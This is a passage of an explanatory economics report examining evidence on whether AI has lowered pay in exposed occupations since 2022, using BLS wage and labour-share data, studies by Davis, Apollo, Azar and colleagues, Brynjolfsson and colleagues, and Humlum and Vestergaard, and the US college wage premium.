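Compounding the four quarterly changes in the June occupational tables of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) gives a 12-month rise in money wages of 4.0 percent for construction, extraction and farm workers and 3.1 percent for office and administrative staff. The table converts these into real terms at three rates of inflation, the middle one being close to the actual rate.

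| Inflation | Construction, extraction and farm workers | Office and administrative staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +1.4% | +0.6% | 0.8 points |
| 3.5% | +0.4% | −0.4% | 0.8 points |
| 4.5% | −0.5% | −1.3% | 0.8 points |

Depending on the price index, real wages rose for both groups, fell for both, or rose for one and fell for the other. The gap between the groups is 0.8 points with every index, so it doesn't depend on how statisticians treat chatbots. But a one-year gap of that size between such broad groups is too small to attribute to AI.

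The price index cancels out of the comparison only if both groups face the same prices. Suppose the electricians' households buy the first basket in the earlier example and the office workers' households buy the second. Prices alone then give the office workers a 5 percent advantage that the comparison leaves out. Housing costs can also distort the comparison if one group is concentrated in expensive cities.

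A change in the gap also doesn't show which group's pay changed. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says in the CNBC report that cheaper software could leave businesses with money to spend elsewhere, which would raise demand for other workers. Programmers would then fall behind partly because other people's pay had risen. To find out whether programmers are worse off than before, researchers still need a price index.

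### American real pay in 2026

News reports in September 2026 said that real wages and salaries were 0.4 percent lower in June than a year earlier. The September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026), published on 30 October, shows a slightly larger fall. The table covers private-sector workers, and its inflation column is derived from the other two.

| Year to | Money wages and salaries | Implied inflation | Real wages and salaries |
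|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | +3.5% | 2.7% | +0.8% |
| March 2026 | +3.4% | 3.3% | +0.1% |
| June 2026 | +3.1% | 3.5% | −0.4% |
| September 2026 | +3.1% | 3.7% | −0.6% |

Real wage growth dropped by 1.4 points between the first row and the last, while nominal wage growth dropped by only 0.4 points. The rest of the drop came from higher inflation. If inflation had stayed at 2.7 percent, real wages would have risen by about 0.4 percent in the year to September.

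Reuters attributes the inflation mostly to the US-Israeli war with Iran, which has raised energy and fertiliser prices, but also mentions the boom in AI investment. AI may therefore have lowered real pay a little by pushing up prices, but that affects electricians as much as accountants.

The slower growth of money wages also has an explanation other than AI. Employers raised pay unusually fast when they were short of workers after the pandemic, and growth has since moved back towards its earlier pace. The data also cover the whole private sector, so if AI had pushed office pay down and manual pay up by the same amount, the two effects would cancel out in the average.

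Employers' spending on benefits rose by 3.9 percent in the year to September, faster than wages, so total compensation, which includes benefits, held up better than wages alone. Much of the pressure comes from health insurance, whose costs are growing at their fastest rate since 2005, according to an economist quoted by Reuters. Workers gain little if their employer pays more for the same medical cover. Union members' money wages rose by 4.3 percent, which was more than average and slightly faster than inflation.

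### The record-low labour share

In the second quarter of 2026 the labour share, counting benefits as well as wages, was 52.8 percent for American businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's figures also make it possible to see which part of the calculation moved:

labour share = unit labour cost ÷ price of output

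unit labour cost = hourly compensation ÷ output per hour

If a worker costs $40 an hour and makes ten items in that time, the labour cost of each item is $4. If each item sells for $8, the labour share is 50 percent. The share falls if the worker makes more items for the same pay, as with automation, but it also falls if only the price rises, say to $9.

The next table applies the formulas to the whole business sector, including farming. The last row is a percentage change in the share, not a change in percentage points.

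| | 2025, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly compensation | +4.5% | +3.5% |
| Output per hour | +2.2% | +2.1% |
| Unit labour cost | +2.2% | +1.4% |
| Price of output | +2.4% | +4.7% |
| Implied labour share | −0.2% | −3.2% |

In 2025 the labour share hardly changed, although AI was already spreading through offices. It then fell sharply, while output per hour grew at almost the same rate as before. The main change was that businesses charged much higher prices without raising pay to match. In the second quarter, their prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4 percent, while unit labour costs rose at 1.2 percent.

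A sudden wave of automation should make output per hour grow faster than usual. The 2.1 percent growth in the table matches the average annual rate for businesses outside farming since 1947. Output per hour grew faster in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, and unit labour costs fell by 0.7 percent (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). But quarterly growth varies widely, and was around 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and less than 1 percent by early 2026. Over the full year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour again rose by 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

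The prices businesses charge for their output also differ from the prices workers pay in shops. In the year to the second quarter, hourly compensation in the business sector fell by 0.3 percent relative to consumer prices and by about 1.1 percent relative to the prices businesses charged. The first figure matters for what workers can buy, and the second for whether employers find it worthwhile to hire another worker. Models with a single final good have only one price, so they can't capture this difference.

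The labour share began falling long before generative AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a figure of 63.9 percent for early 2000, and the bureau published an article about the decline in 2017. Some researchers blame decades of automation, which would fit Restrepo's findings about computers, but that does not imply that chatbots caused the record low in 2026.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises the figures. It lowered the share for the first quarter from 54.1 percent, the figure reported by the job site Indeed's Hiring Lab, to 53.7 percent. Its first estimate for the second quarter, released in August, was 52.9 percent. Revisions of this size don't affect the long decline, but they can distort a comparison between neighbouring quarters.

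A second measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, also reached a record low of 49.6 percent in the third quarter, while profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This figure is lower than the bureau's partly because it includes only employees, whereas the bureau also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay.

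Neither measure separates office workers from electricians, or profits at AI companies from profits at oil companies. Wages can also rise while the labour share falls, as in one of Trammell's examples. Acemoglu told CNBC that he had seen no convincing evidence that AI had significantly affected wages in any industry or group of workers, though he thought the evidence for an effect on entry-level jobs was growing.

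## Pay in AI-exposed occupations since 2022

National pay figures combine the occupations AI affects with all the others, so researchers give each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could do or already does. They then check whether the pay trend in high-scoring occupations changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their estimates range from a rise in earnings to a fall of almost 11 percent in starting pay.

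### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = pay growth in exposed occupations − pay growth in less exposed occupations

Suppose market researchers' hourly pay rises from $40 to $43, or 7.5 percent, while pest controllers' pay rises from $20 to $22.40, or 12 percent. The estimated effect of exposure is −4.5 percentage points, even though the market researchers got a raise. Adjusting pay for inflation would barely change this estimate.

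The estimate measures AI's effect only if pay in exposed and other occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether the two grew at the same rate before 2022, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also can't show whether AI lowered pay in exposed occupations or raised it in the others.

Many studies use the score itself instead of sorting occupations into two groups. They estimate how much pay changes as the score rises from 0 to 1. If that change is −8 percent, an occupation that scores 0.6 higher than another has lost about 5 percent in relative pay.

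### What the scores measure

| Score | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | How well ten uses of AI match the abilities a job requires |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Which of a job's tasks a language model could do or speed up |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Which of a job's tasks people have been seen doing with Anthropic's model, Claude |

The first two scores estimate what AI could do, and they rank occupations similarly. Edlich and Slok (2026) report a correlation of 0.85 between them in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. The Anthropic score measures actual use, and its correlations with the other two are only 0.55 and 0.65.

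Some of its results are surprising. Computer programmers have the highest score, 0.75, but software developers score only 0.29. Payroll clerks score 0.05, the same as structural ironworkers. Payroll work is easier to do with software than ironwork is, so the low score probably means that few payroll clerks use Claude for it. Edlich and Slok also cite a survey showing that chat logs overcount generic activities such as editing and programming.

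Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cautions that scores that estimate what AI could do depend on how researchers divide jobs into tasks and, in some cases, on whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities.

### The Dallas Fed study and the value of experience

Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared 205 American occupations using the AI exposure score by Felten and colleagues. He reported in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026) that exposure had no relationship with wage growth after autumn 2022.

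Jobs in the most exposed tenth of industries fell by 1 percent, while total employment grew by about 2.5 percent. In computer systems design, jobs fell by 5 percent, but average weekly pay rose by 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. Part of that rise may have come from firms hiring fewer junior workers, whose lower pay would have pulled down the average.

Davis suspected that the average was flat because gains in some occupations offset losses in others. To separate the two groups, he used the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds beginners' pay. The median premium across the 205 occupations is 40 percent, which means that if beginners earn $20 an hour, experienced workers earn $28. The premium is below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and above 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts.

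Davis then let the effect of exposure vary with the premium. His published estimates imply roughly:

effect on yearly wage growth, in percentage points = −0.28 + 0.0058 × experience premium in percent

With no premium, raising exposure by one standard deviation lowers wage growth by 0.28 points a year. At the median premium, the effect is −0.05 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect turns positive at a premium of about 48 percent and reaches 0.2 points for occupations at the 90th percentile of the premium.

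Davis explains the pattern by distinguishing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. AI can replace a new graduate who has mostly codified knowledge. For an experienced lawyer, textbook work is a minor part of the job, so handing it to AI leaves more time for work that requires judgement. This resembles Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise.

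The explanation is plausible, but the experience premium is an indirect measure of tacit knowledge. Experienced lawyers also earn more because they have their own clients. At the low end, the comparison is partly between exposed jobs, such as ticket agent, and unexposed ones, such as fast-food cook. Restaurants raised pay quickly when they were short of staff after the pandemic, which could make it look as if AI had hurt ticket agents' pay.

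The effects are also small. A loss of 0.28 points a year adds up to less than 1 percent over three years, while average wage growth across the 205 occupations was about 2.2 points a year above its pre-pandemic trend.

### Apollo's estimate of a 6.7 percent loss

Edlich and Slok found a much larger effect. They work for Apollo, an investment firm that says it may hold positions related to its published analyses. Their July 2026 paper uses the Anthropic score and average pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5, and only 11 do.

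According to the paper, real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok infer that firms are turning AI's productivity gains into lower pay instead of layoffs. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

The term "wage growth" is misleading because the regression uses the logarithm of the pay level. The result means that pay from 2023 to 2025 was about 6.5 percent lower than expected based on pay in other occupations. Yearly growth didn't drop by that much.

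The paper's own appendix also gives reasons to doubt the figure. The table shows six of the 11 occupations.

| Occupation | Anthropic score | Real pay, 2022 to 2024 | Jobs, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −6.1% | −17.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | +2.6% | −5.3% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | +3.2% | −14.0% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −1.5% | −11.5% |
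| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | −0.2% | +16.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | −5.4% | −12.1% |

Real pay fell by an average of 0.9 percent across the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4 percent across the other 310. The gap of 1.3 percentage points is far smaller than 6.7. Customer service representatives make up almost half of the 5.8 million workers in the 11 occupations, and their real pay rose faster than average.

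The main estimate covers a longer period, comparing average pay from 2023 to 2025 with that from 2015 to 2022. It therefore includes any gap that opened before ChatGPT, as well as changes in 2025.

The estimated loss also depends heavily on the score above which an occupation counts as highly exposed. With a cut-off of 0.4, the loss is 1.9 percent. With a cut-off of 0.6, it is 1.7 percent and no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok write that their main estimate lies between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either.

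One possible explanation is that some of the published results use the score itself instead of the cut-off. The paper gives an estimate for blue-collar workers, which would be impossible with a cut-off because none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar. If the 6.7 percent also describes a rise in the score from 0 to 1, the loss is smaller. The score averages 0.63 in the 11 occupations and 0.17 across all occupations, so the pay gap between them would be about 3 percent.

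The same problem affects the most striking result, a 24.3 percent loss for service workers. The official classification puts only one of the 11 occupations, medical transcriptionists, among service jobs, and their real pay fell by 1.5 percent in two years. The paper's examples of service workers include concierges, whose exposure score is 0.19. If the estimate describes a full one-point rise in the score, it implies that a concierge would lose less than 5 percent compared with someone in a job with no exposure. Edlich and Slok themselves advise caution because the estimate is based on only 239 yearly observations.

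They also found a 10.7 percent loss in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no significant loss in the highest-paid quarter. AI could be hurting low-paid office workers most, and Davis's results for jobs with a low experience premium might support this. But cooks and cleaners got fast raises after the pandemic, which would also make low-paid office workers fall behind them.

According to the CNBC report summarised by 凤凰网, Ben Zipperer accepts that AI could reduce demand for some jobs and lower their pay, but considers Apollo's sample too small to be convincing. Daron Acemoglu is also unconvinced, noting that many occupations still make little use of specialised AI tools. David Autor's objection applies to exposure studies in general. An occupation's exposure doesn't show whether AI takes over its expert tasks or its routine ones, and the two have opposite effects on pay.

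### Using the occupational survey over time

Edlich and Slok used pay data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a large survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The survey's use in research on AI and wages is in dispute. The labour economist Guy Berger discussed its "proper usage" in September 2026, in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*.

The survey is designed mainly to compare occupations at one point in time. The bureau combines six rounds of data, collected every six months over three years, to get enough answers for small occupations. An estimate for one year therefore includes a good deal of older data.

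| Estimate for | Rounds collected after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1 of 6 |
| May 2024 | 3 of 6 |
| May 2025 | 5 of 6 |

A sudden fall in pay in early 2023 would show up only gradually, so studies that treat 2023 as a year with AI may underestimate AI's effect on pay. The bureau has also changed its occupational categories and its estimation method since 2015, which can make pay appear to jump when it hasn't.

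Some of the pay changes in Apollo's appendix are hard to believe. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay apparently fell by 52 percent for radio announcers and disc jockeys and rose by 33 percent for fashion designers. Such errors distort an average of 11 occupations more than an average of hundreds.

### Falling pay for new jobs

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses the same survey more carefully and adds data on individual workers. It covers only industries that rely heavily on knowledge work, such as finance, information and professional services, and measures exposure to AI with the score by Eloundou and colleagues.

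In the survey data, Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same industry and year, so a bad year for banks doesn't count as an effect of AI. They also adjust for each occupation's suitability for remote work and match occupational categories across years. They report their results as the difference between an occupation at the 10th percentile of AI exposure and one at the 90th.

By this measure, exposure lowered real median pay by 6.7 percent in 2024 and 4.9 percent in 2025. The number of jobs didn't change detectably. Pay in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2022, which makes the result more credible than Apollo's.

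The size of the effect is less certain. Azar and colleagues give more weight to some occupations so that those with high and low exposure are otherwise similar. Without these weights, the estimated average loss since 2023 is about 1.3 percent instead of 4.6 percent, though still statistically significant.

Low-exposure occupations in these industries probably include many cleaners and security guards, because the study covers firms that supply cleaning and security services. The estimate may therefore be partly a comparison of office workers with manual workers, as in the popular claim. If so, some of the gap could come from rising manual pay.

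The data on individuals come from Revelio, a company that collects online résumés, professional profiles and job advertisements. Azar and colleagues use the data to compare jobs within the same firm and year, up to June 2026.

| Measure of pay | Loss from high exposure, latest year |
|---|---|
| Median pay in the employer survey | 4.9% |
| Pay offered in job advertisements | 8.7% |
| Starting pay in new jobs | 10.8% |

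The larger effect for new jobs makes sense. If a firm offers new hires 8.7 percent less and replaces 15 percent of its staff in a year, average pay falls by only 1.3 percent that year.

Revelio estimates most people's starting pay from advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a government survey, using details such as the job title and employer. The 10.8 percent figure is therefore partly the output of a model. Pay in advertisements is a more direct measure, but California and Washington began requiring employers to state pay ranges in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. This changed which advertisements include pay. Comparing jobs within the same firm and adjusting for changes in each city should remove much of the distortion, but perhaps not all.

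Azar and colleagues also separated seniority from age. By 2026, AI exposure had lowered starting pay by about 7.5 percent in junior positions and 3.2 percent in mid-level ones, with no significant effect in senior ones. Among people in junior positions, those over 40 lost the most, so low rank seems to matter more than youth.

Workers who listed AI skills on their profiles earned 8 to 9 percent more in new jobs than similar colleagues. Learning to use AI may not have caused the difference, since ambitious workers may be more likely to list the skills. Starting pay tended to be lower where such skills were more common.

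### Fewer chances to leave

Part of the pay loss may come from employers' bargaining power, because exposed workers mostly kept their jobs but found it harder to get a better one. Azar and colleagues found that high exposure to AI reduced the rate at which people moved straight to another job by 2.8 percentage points, or more than a quarter of its earlier level, but didn't raise the rate at which people left work for longer periods.

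Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found a similar change in American household and employer surveys. Since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure than for others. Pay also used to grow faster for more exposed workers, but this advantage has weakened markedly.

In a competitive market, an employer who pays less than a worker adds would lose that worker to another firm. If workers have few other offers, the employer can keep more of the difference. Azar and colleagues calculate how much from the elasticity of separation, which measures how strongly lower pay drives people to leave:

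gap between what a worker adds and the wage, as a share of the wage = 1 ÷ (2 × elasticity of separation)

For the most exposed fifth of workers, the elasticity fell in absolute value from 5.2 to 2.9 after ChatGPT's release. The gap between the value a worker adds and the wage therefore grew from about 10 percent of the wage to 17 percent. A worker who adds $50 an hour in value would have earned about $45.60 an hour before the release and $42.70 after it, even though AI hadn't made the work any less valuable.

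Azar and colleagues treat this as an illustration, because the formula leaves out bargaining, perks and firms' internal pay rules. Their data also don't show why workers became less likely to leave. Job offers would also become scarcer if employers just needed fewer workers in exposed occupations.

### Fewer young workers on the same base pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about pay and jobs. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 revision covers millions of workers up to June 2026.

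Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and most of the adjustment came from reduced hiring.

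Base pay moved little. This fits employers' reluctance to cut nominal wages, but workers may still have lost income. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that base pay excludes bonuses, shares and other variable pay. An analyst whose bonus fell from $15,000 to $5,000 would show no change in base pay. Base pay data also omit people who never got a job.

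The fall in employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, like Davis, find a difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Young workers lost jobs in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

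Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of this is due to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before people used generative AI widely. After improvements to the data, estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring point the same way but are more sensitive to the researchers' modeling choices than before.

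The Stanford and Azar results are hard to reconcile completely. Azar and colleagues find no job losses across all ages combined, but that total could hide a fall among workers under 26. They also find lower starting pay for people aged 22 to 30 in junior positions, which should eventually affect base pay in payroll records. Some of the conflict may come from Revelio's modelling of pay or from differences between ADP's clients and the firms in Revelio's data.

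### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they use AI, which an exposure score doesn't show, and linked their answers to official Danish records of monthly earnings and hours. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers.

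One study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Users already earned more before the release, but the gap didn't grow afterward. Average effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 percent by December 2024. The study found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. In its survey, 98 percent of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings, according to RFBerlin's summary, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

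Chatbots changed what people did at work. In workplaces that encouraged their use, provided them and offered training, 93 percent of workers had tried them and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. Some took on new tasks, such as checking AI output for legal accuracy or detecting AI-written homework.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to affect average earnings. Chatbots may not have caused the faster growth, since people often change occupation because they have found better-paid work.

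The Danish study is the strongest evidence on whether using a chatbot changes a person's own pay, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI lowers pay across an occupation. If AI made advertising copy so cheap that every copywriter's pay fell by 5 percent, whether or not they used AI, comparing users with non-users would show no effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the idea that firms hired fewer beginners because they had adopted AI. But the same limit applies to this result. Firms without AI may have hired less because they lost customers to firms with it.

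The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents that can complete long tasks alone became common. In Revelio's data, the effect on starting pay grew until 2026.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different people's pay and compare it with different groups.

| Study | Whose pay | Compared with | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Workers in 205 occupations | Less exposed occupations | None on average |
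| Edlich and Slok | Workers in 321 occupations | Occupations scoring below 0.5 | −6.7% |
| Azar and colleagues, survey | Workers in knowledge industries | Less exposed occupations in the same industry | −4.9% |
| Azar and colleagues, advertisements | Applicants for new jobs | Less exposed jobs in the same firm | −8.7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | People on ADP payrolls | Less exposed occupations | Little change in base pay |
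| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users | Similar non-users | None above 2% |

The results depend on which exposure score is used, even with the same pay data. When Azar and colleagues replaced their score with Anthropic's in the Revelio data, the fall in starting pay for a one-point rise in exposure shrank from about 13 percent to 4 percent, though the two scores are spread differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), by contrast, finds that earnings rose in more exposed occupations.

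A study of whole industries can also miss losses in particular occupations. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago, points out that large firms can cut jobs in automated occupations while new firms expand the industry's total employment. A similar effect may explain why average pay in computer systems design rose quickly in Davis's figures, while programmers' real pay fell in Apollo's.

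The end of the technology hiring boom complicates all the American studies. Software companies hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Suppose the boom had pushed programmers' pay 5 percent above normal by 2022. If pay returned to normal by 2025, a comparison starting in 2022 would show a loss of nearly 5 percent even if AI had no effect.

The boom could explain why Azar and colleagues find the largest fall in starting pay in the information industry and in firms with more than 250 employees. However, if the boom had inflated pay in exposed occupations, their pay should have risen faster than pay in other occupations before 2022, and it did not. The effect also remains when Azar and colleagues compare jobs in the same detailed occupation, which removes the effect of any nationwide slump in programming. That comparison relies on small differences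 in how they classify similar jobs, so errors in job titles could matter more.

The Stanford results are also hard to explain by the boom alone. The employment gap persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. By November 2022, exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

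Autor's objection offers another reason why an average effect can be close to zero. If AI raises pay by 5 percent in half of the exposed occupations and lowers it by 5 percent in the other half, a study that only measures exposure will find no average effect. Davis's results follow this pattern, though his effects are much smaller. Edlich and Slok cite an analysis by the consulting firm PwC of more than a billion job advertisements, which found that pay in exposed jobs grew considerably faster where AI complemented workers' expertise than where it lowered the skill needed.

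## The pay gap between graduates and manual workers since 2022

Graduates hold a large share of the jobs most exposed to AI, so falling pay in those jobs should narrow the gap between graduates and everyone else. The gap has narrowed in the United States, where the college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín calculated these figures from a monthly household survey in a 2026 paper, and Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* includes the abstract.

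These figures are differences in logarithms. To turn them into percentages:

premium in percent = 100 × (e^(log premium) − 1)

Graduates earned about 87 percent more than other workers in 2022 and 78 percent more in 2026. For every $20 that workers without a degree earned, the average graduate earned $37.40 in 2022 and about $35.50 in 2026.

### From a smaller premium to weaker demand

The premium can fall because there are more graduates or because employers want fewer of them. Economists separate the two with the supply-and-demand model behind the race between education and technology:

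growth of relative demand = elasticity of substitution × change in the log premium + growth of relative supply

The premium fell by 0.051. With Acemoglu and Autor's elasticity of 1.6, the first term is about −8 percent, so relative demand fell unless the ratio of graduates to other workers grew by at least 8 percent in four years. The table shows how the change in relative demand varies with that ratio in a hypothetical economy where graduates initially make up 42 percent of the workforce.

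| Graduates' share four years later | Growth of relative supply | Implied change in relative demand |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | None | −8% |
| 43% | +4% | −4% |
| 44% | +8% | None |
| 45% | +12% | +4% |

Azar and colleagues estimate that demand for graduates fell, the first sustained fall in a series that goes back to 1914. But a one-percentage-point difference in graduates' share shifts the estimate by 4 points, so small errors in counting graduates can change it substantially.

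"Demand" is also a residual, so it includes anything other than the number of workers that changes relative pay, such as a higher minimum wage or a shortage of cooks. In April 2023 the Census Bureau stopped recording top earners' pay in the survey at a fixed cap and began using an average that it recalculates every month. *Practice Makes Perfect* warns that this can inflate the measured premium in exposed occupations, so the change can't explain why the premium fell.

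### How much of the fall AI could explain

Azar and colleagues then estimate how much of the fall goes together with exposure to AI:

part linked to AI = pay loss from full exposure × difference in average exposure between graduates and others

By 2026, full exposure lowered pay by about 8 percent (0.086 in logarithms) compared with no exposure. The published results imply that graduates' average exposure score is about 0.17 higher than other workers'. Multiplying 0.086 by 0.17 gives 0.014, roughly 28 percent of the fall in the graduate premium. Without this effect, the premium in 2026 would have been about 80 percent instead of 78.

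Graduates and non-graduates differ little in their exposure to AI because so many people without degrees work in offices. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that 37 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter have no bachelor's degree. When AI lowers the pay of a payroll clerk without a degree, it also lowers average non-graduate pay, which helps sustain the graduate pay premium.

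The 28 percent could be too high, because it comes from comparing exposed jobs with others whose pay may have risen for unrelated reasons. It could also be too low. If a graduate can't find work as an analyst and waits tables instead, graduates' average pay falls, but the estimate doesn't include this as an effect of AI because restaurant work has little exposure to it. Azar and colleagues call their results noncausal, and Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract, doesn't think AI caused the change.

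Some effects on graduates may also take years to appear. *Practice Makes Perfect* cites research that followed American workers to age 60 and found that the graduate pay premium grows from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at 55, as graduates move into professional jobs where experience pays more. If AI keeps young graduates out of those jobs now, their pay could lag most in middle age.

### A premium that had already stopped growing

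The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) publishes yearly estimates of the premium. These are lower than the estimates in Azar and colleagues' paper, so only the changes over time within each series are comparable.

| Year | Log premium | In percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 0.313 | 37% |
| 2000 | 0.488 | 63% |
| 2015 | 0.519 | 68% |
| 2022 | 0.521 | 68% |
| 2023 | 0.510 | 67% |

The premium was almost the same in 2022 as in 2015. A fall of 0.051 from the 2022 level would return EPI's series to its 1998 value, so the recent drop is large by historical standards.

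Economists were trying to explain the flat college wage premium before people began to blame AI. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) fitted a supply-and-demand model to survey data from the early 1960s to 2023, with separate components for age and gender. They attribute the stagnation mainly to a change in demand, as technology stopped favouring skilled workers as strongly as before. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* dates the plateau to about 2000, when the pay gap between graduates and workers with a high-school diploma reached 79 percent.

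In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) attribute the slowdown to the ageing of technologies, which need skilled people at first and less skilled people later. Inventors created new technologies faster from the 1970s, but the pace tapered off in the 2000s, so a growing share of the technology in use was old and needed fewer graduates. In their model, which does not include generative AI, the skill premium rises by 32 percent and then begins to fall in the 2010s.

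Graduates' share of workers also rose, from under 15 percent in the 1960s to over 40 percent in 2022, according to the Cleveland Fed (2025). All this explains a plateau, and perhaps a slow decline, better than it explains a sharp fall after seven flat years. Something probably changed around 2022, but AI wasn't the only new development in the labour market.

### Fast growth in low pay after the pandemic

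When the American economy reopened, employers were short of staff and competed hardest for low-paid workers. Research by David Autor and others, cited in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), found that within three years this competition reversed about a third of the rise in wage inequality over the previous four decades. The raises went mostly to people who changed jobs, as one would expect when employers compete for workers.

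In *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, Garcia and Glasner (2026) of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, find the same connection over a longer period. They track real wages at several percentiles from December 1982. Almost all broad gains came when unemployment had stayed at or below 5 percent for at least three years. The median wage grew by 2.6 percent a year in the late-1990s boom but only 0.36 percent a year in the long stagnation that followed.

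The next table combines real wage growth from EPI's *Wage growth stalled for low-wage workers in 2025* with pay levels from EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. The middle column lists manual occupations whose official median pay for May 2025 was close to the pay level in the same row, assuming full-time work.

| Percentile | Hourly pay, 2025 | Occupation with similar median pay | Real growth per year, 2019–2024 | Real growth, 2025 |
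|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $14.56 | | +2.4% | −0.3% |
| 20th | $17.22 | Home health and personal care aides | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| 40th | $22.42 | Construction labourers and helpers | +1.1% | +1.9% |
| 60th | $30.36 | Electricians | +0.9% | +1.3% |
| 80th | $46.17 | Registered nurses | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 90th | $64.52 | | +1.1% | +0.4% |

The growth rates are for levels of pay, not for the occupations listed beside them. Still, fast growth in low pay is poor evidence of a boom in the skilled trades, because the typical electrician earns more than most American workers, and pay at that level grew no faster than median pay.

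AI also doesn't explain the timing well. The Cleveland Fed (2026) reports that real pay at the 10th percentile grew through 2022 and 2023, then stopped growing. By the third quarter of 2025 it was falling slightly, for the first time since 2014 outside the pandemic. If cheaper knowledge work were raising the pay of cleaners and kitchen staff, their gains should have grown as AI spread.

The pay gap between low-paid workers and everyone else narrowed, and most of that narrowing lasted through November 2025, according to Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted*. But the Richmond Fed notes that pay has grown faster for workers in the middle than for the bottom tenth since 2022.

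### Did manual pay rise or graduate pay fall?

The graduate log pay premium fell by 0.051, so graduates' real pay fell unless other workers' real pay rose by more than about 5 percent.

| Change in other workers' real pay, 2022–2026 | Implied change in graduates' real pay |
|---|---|
| +8% | +3% |
| +5% | None |
| +2% | −3% |
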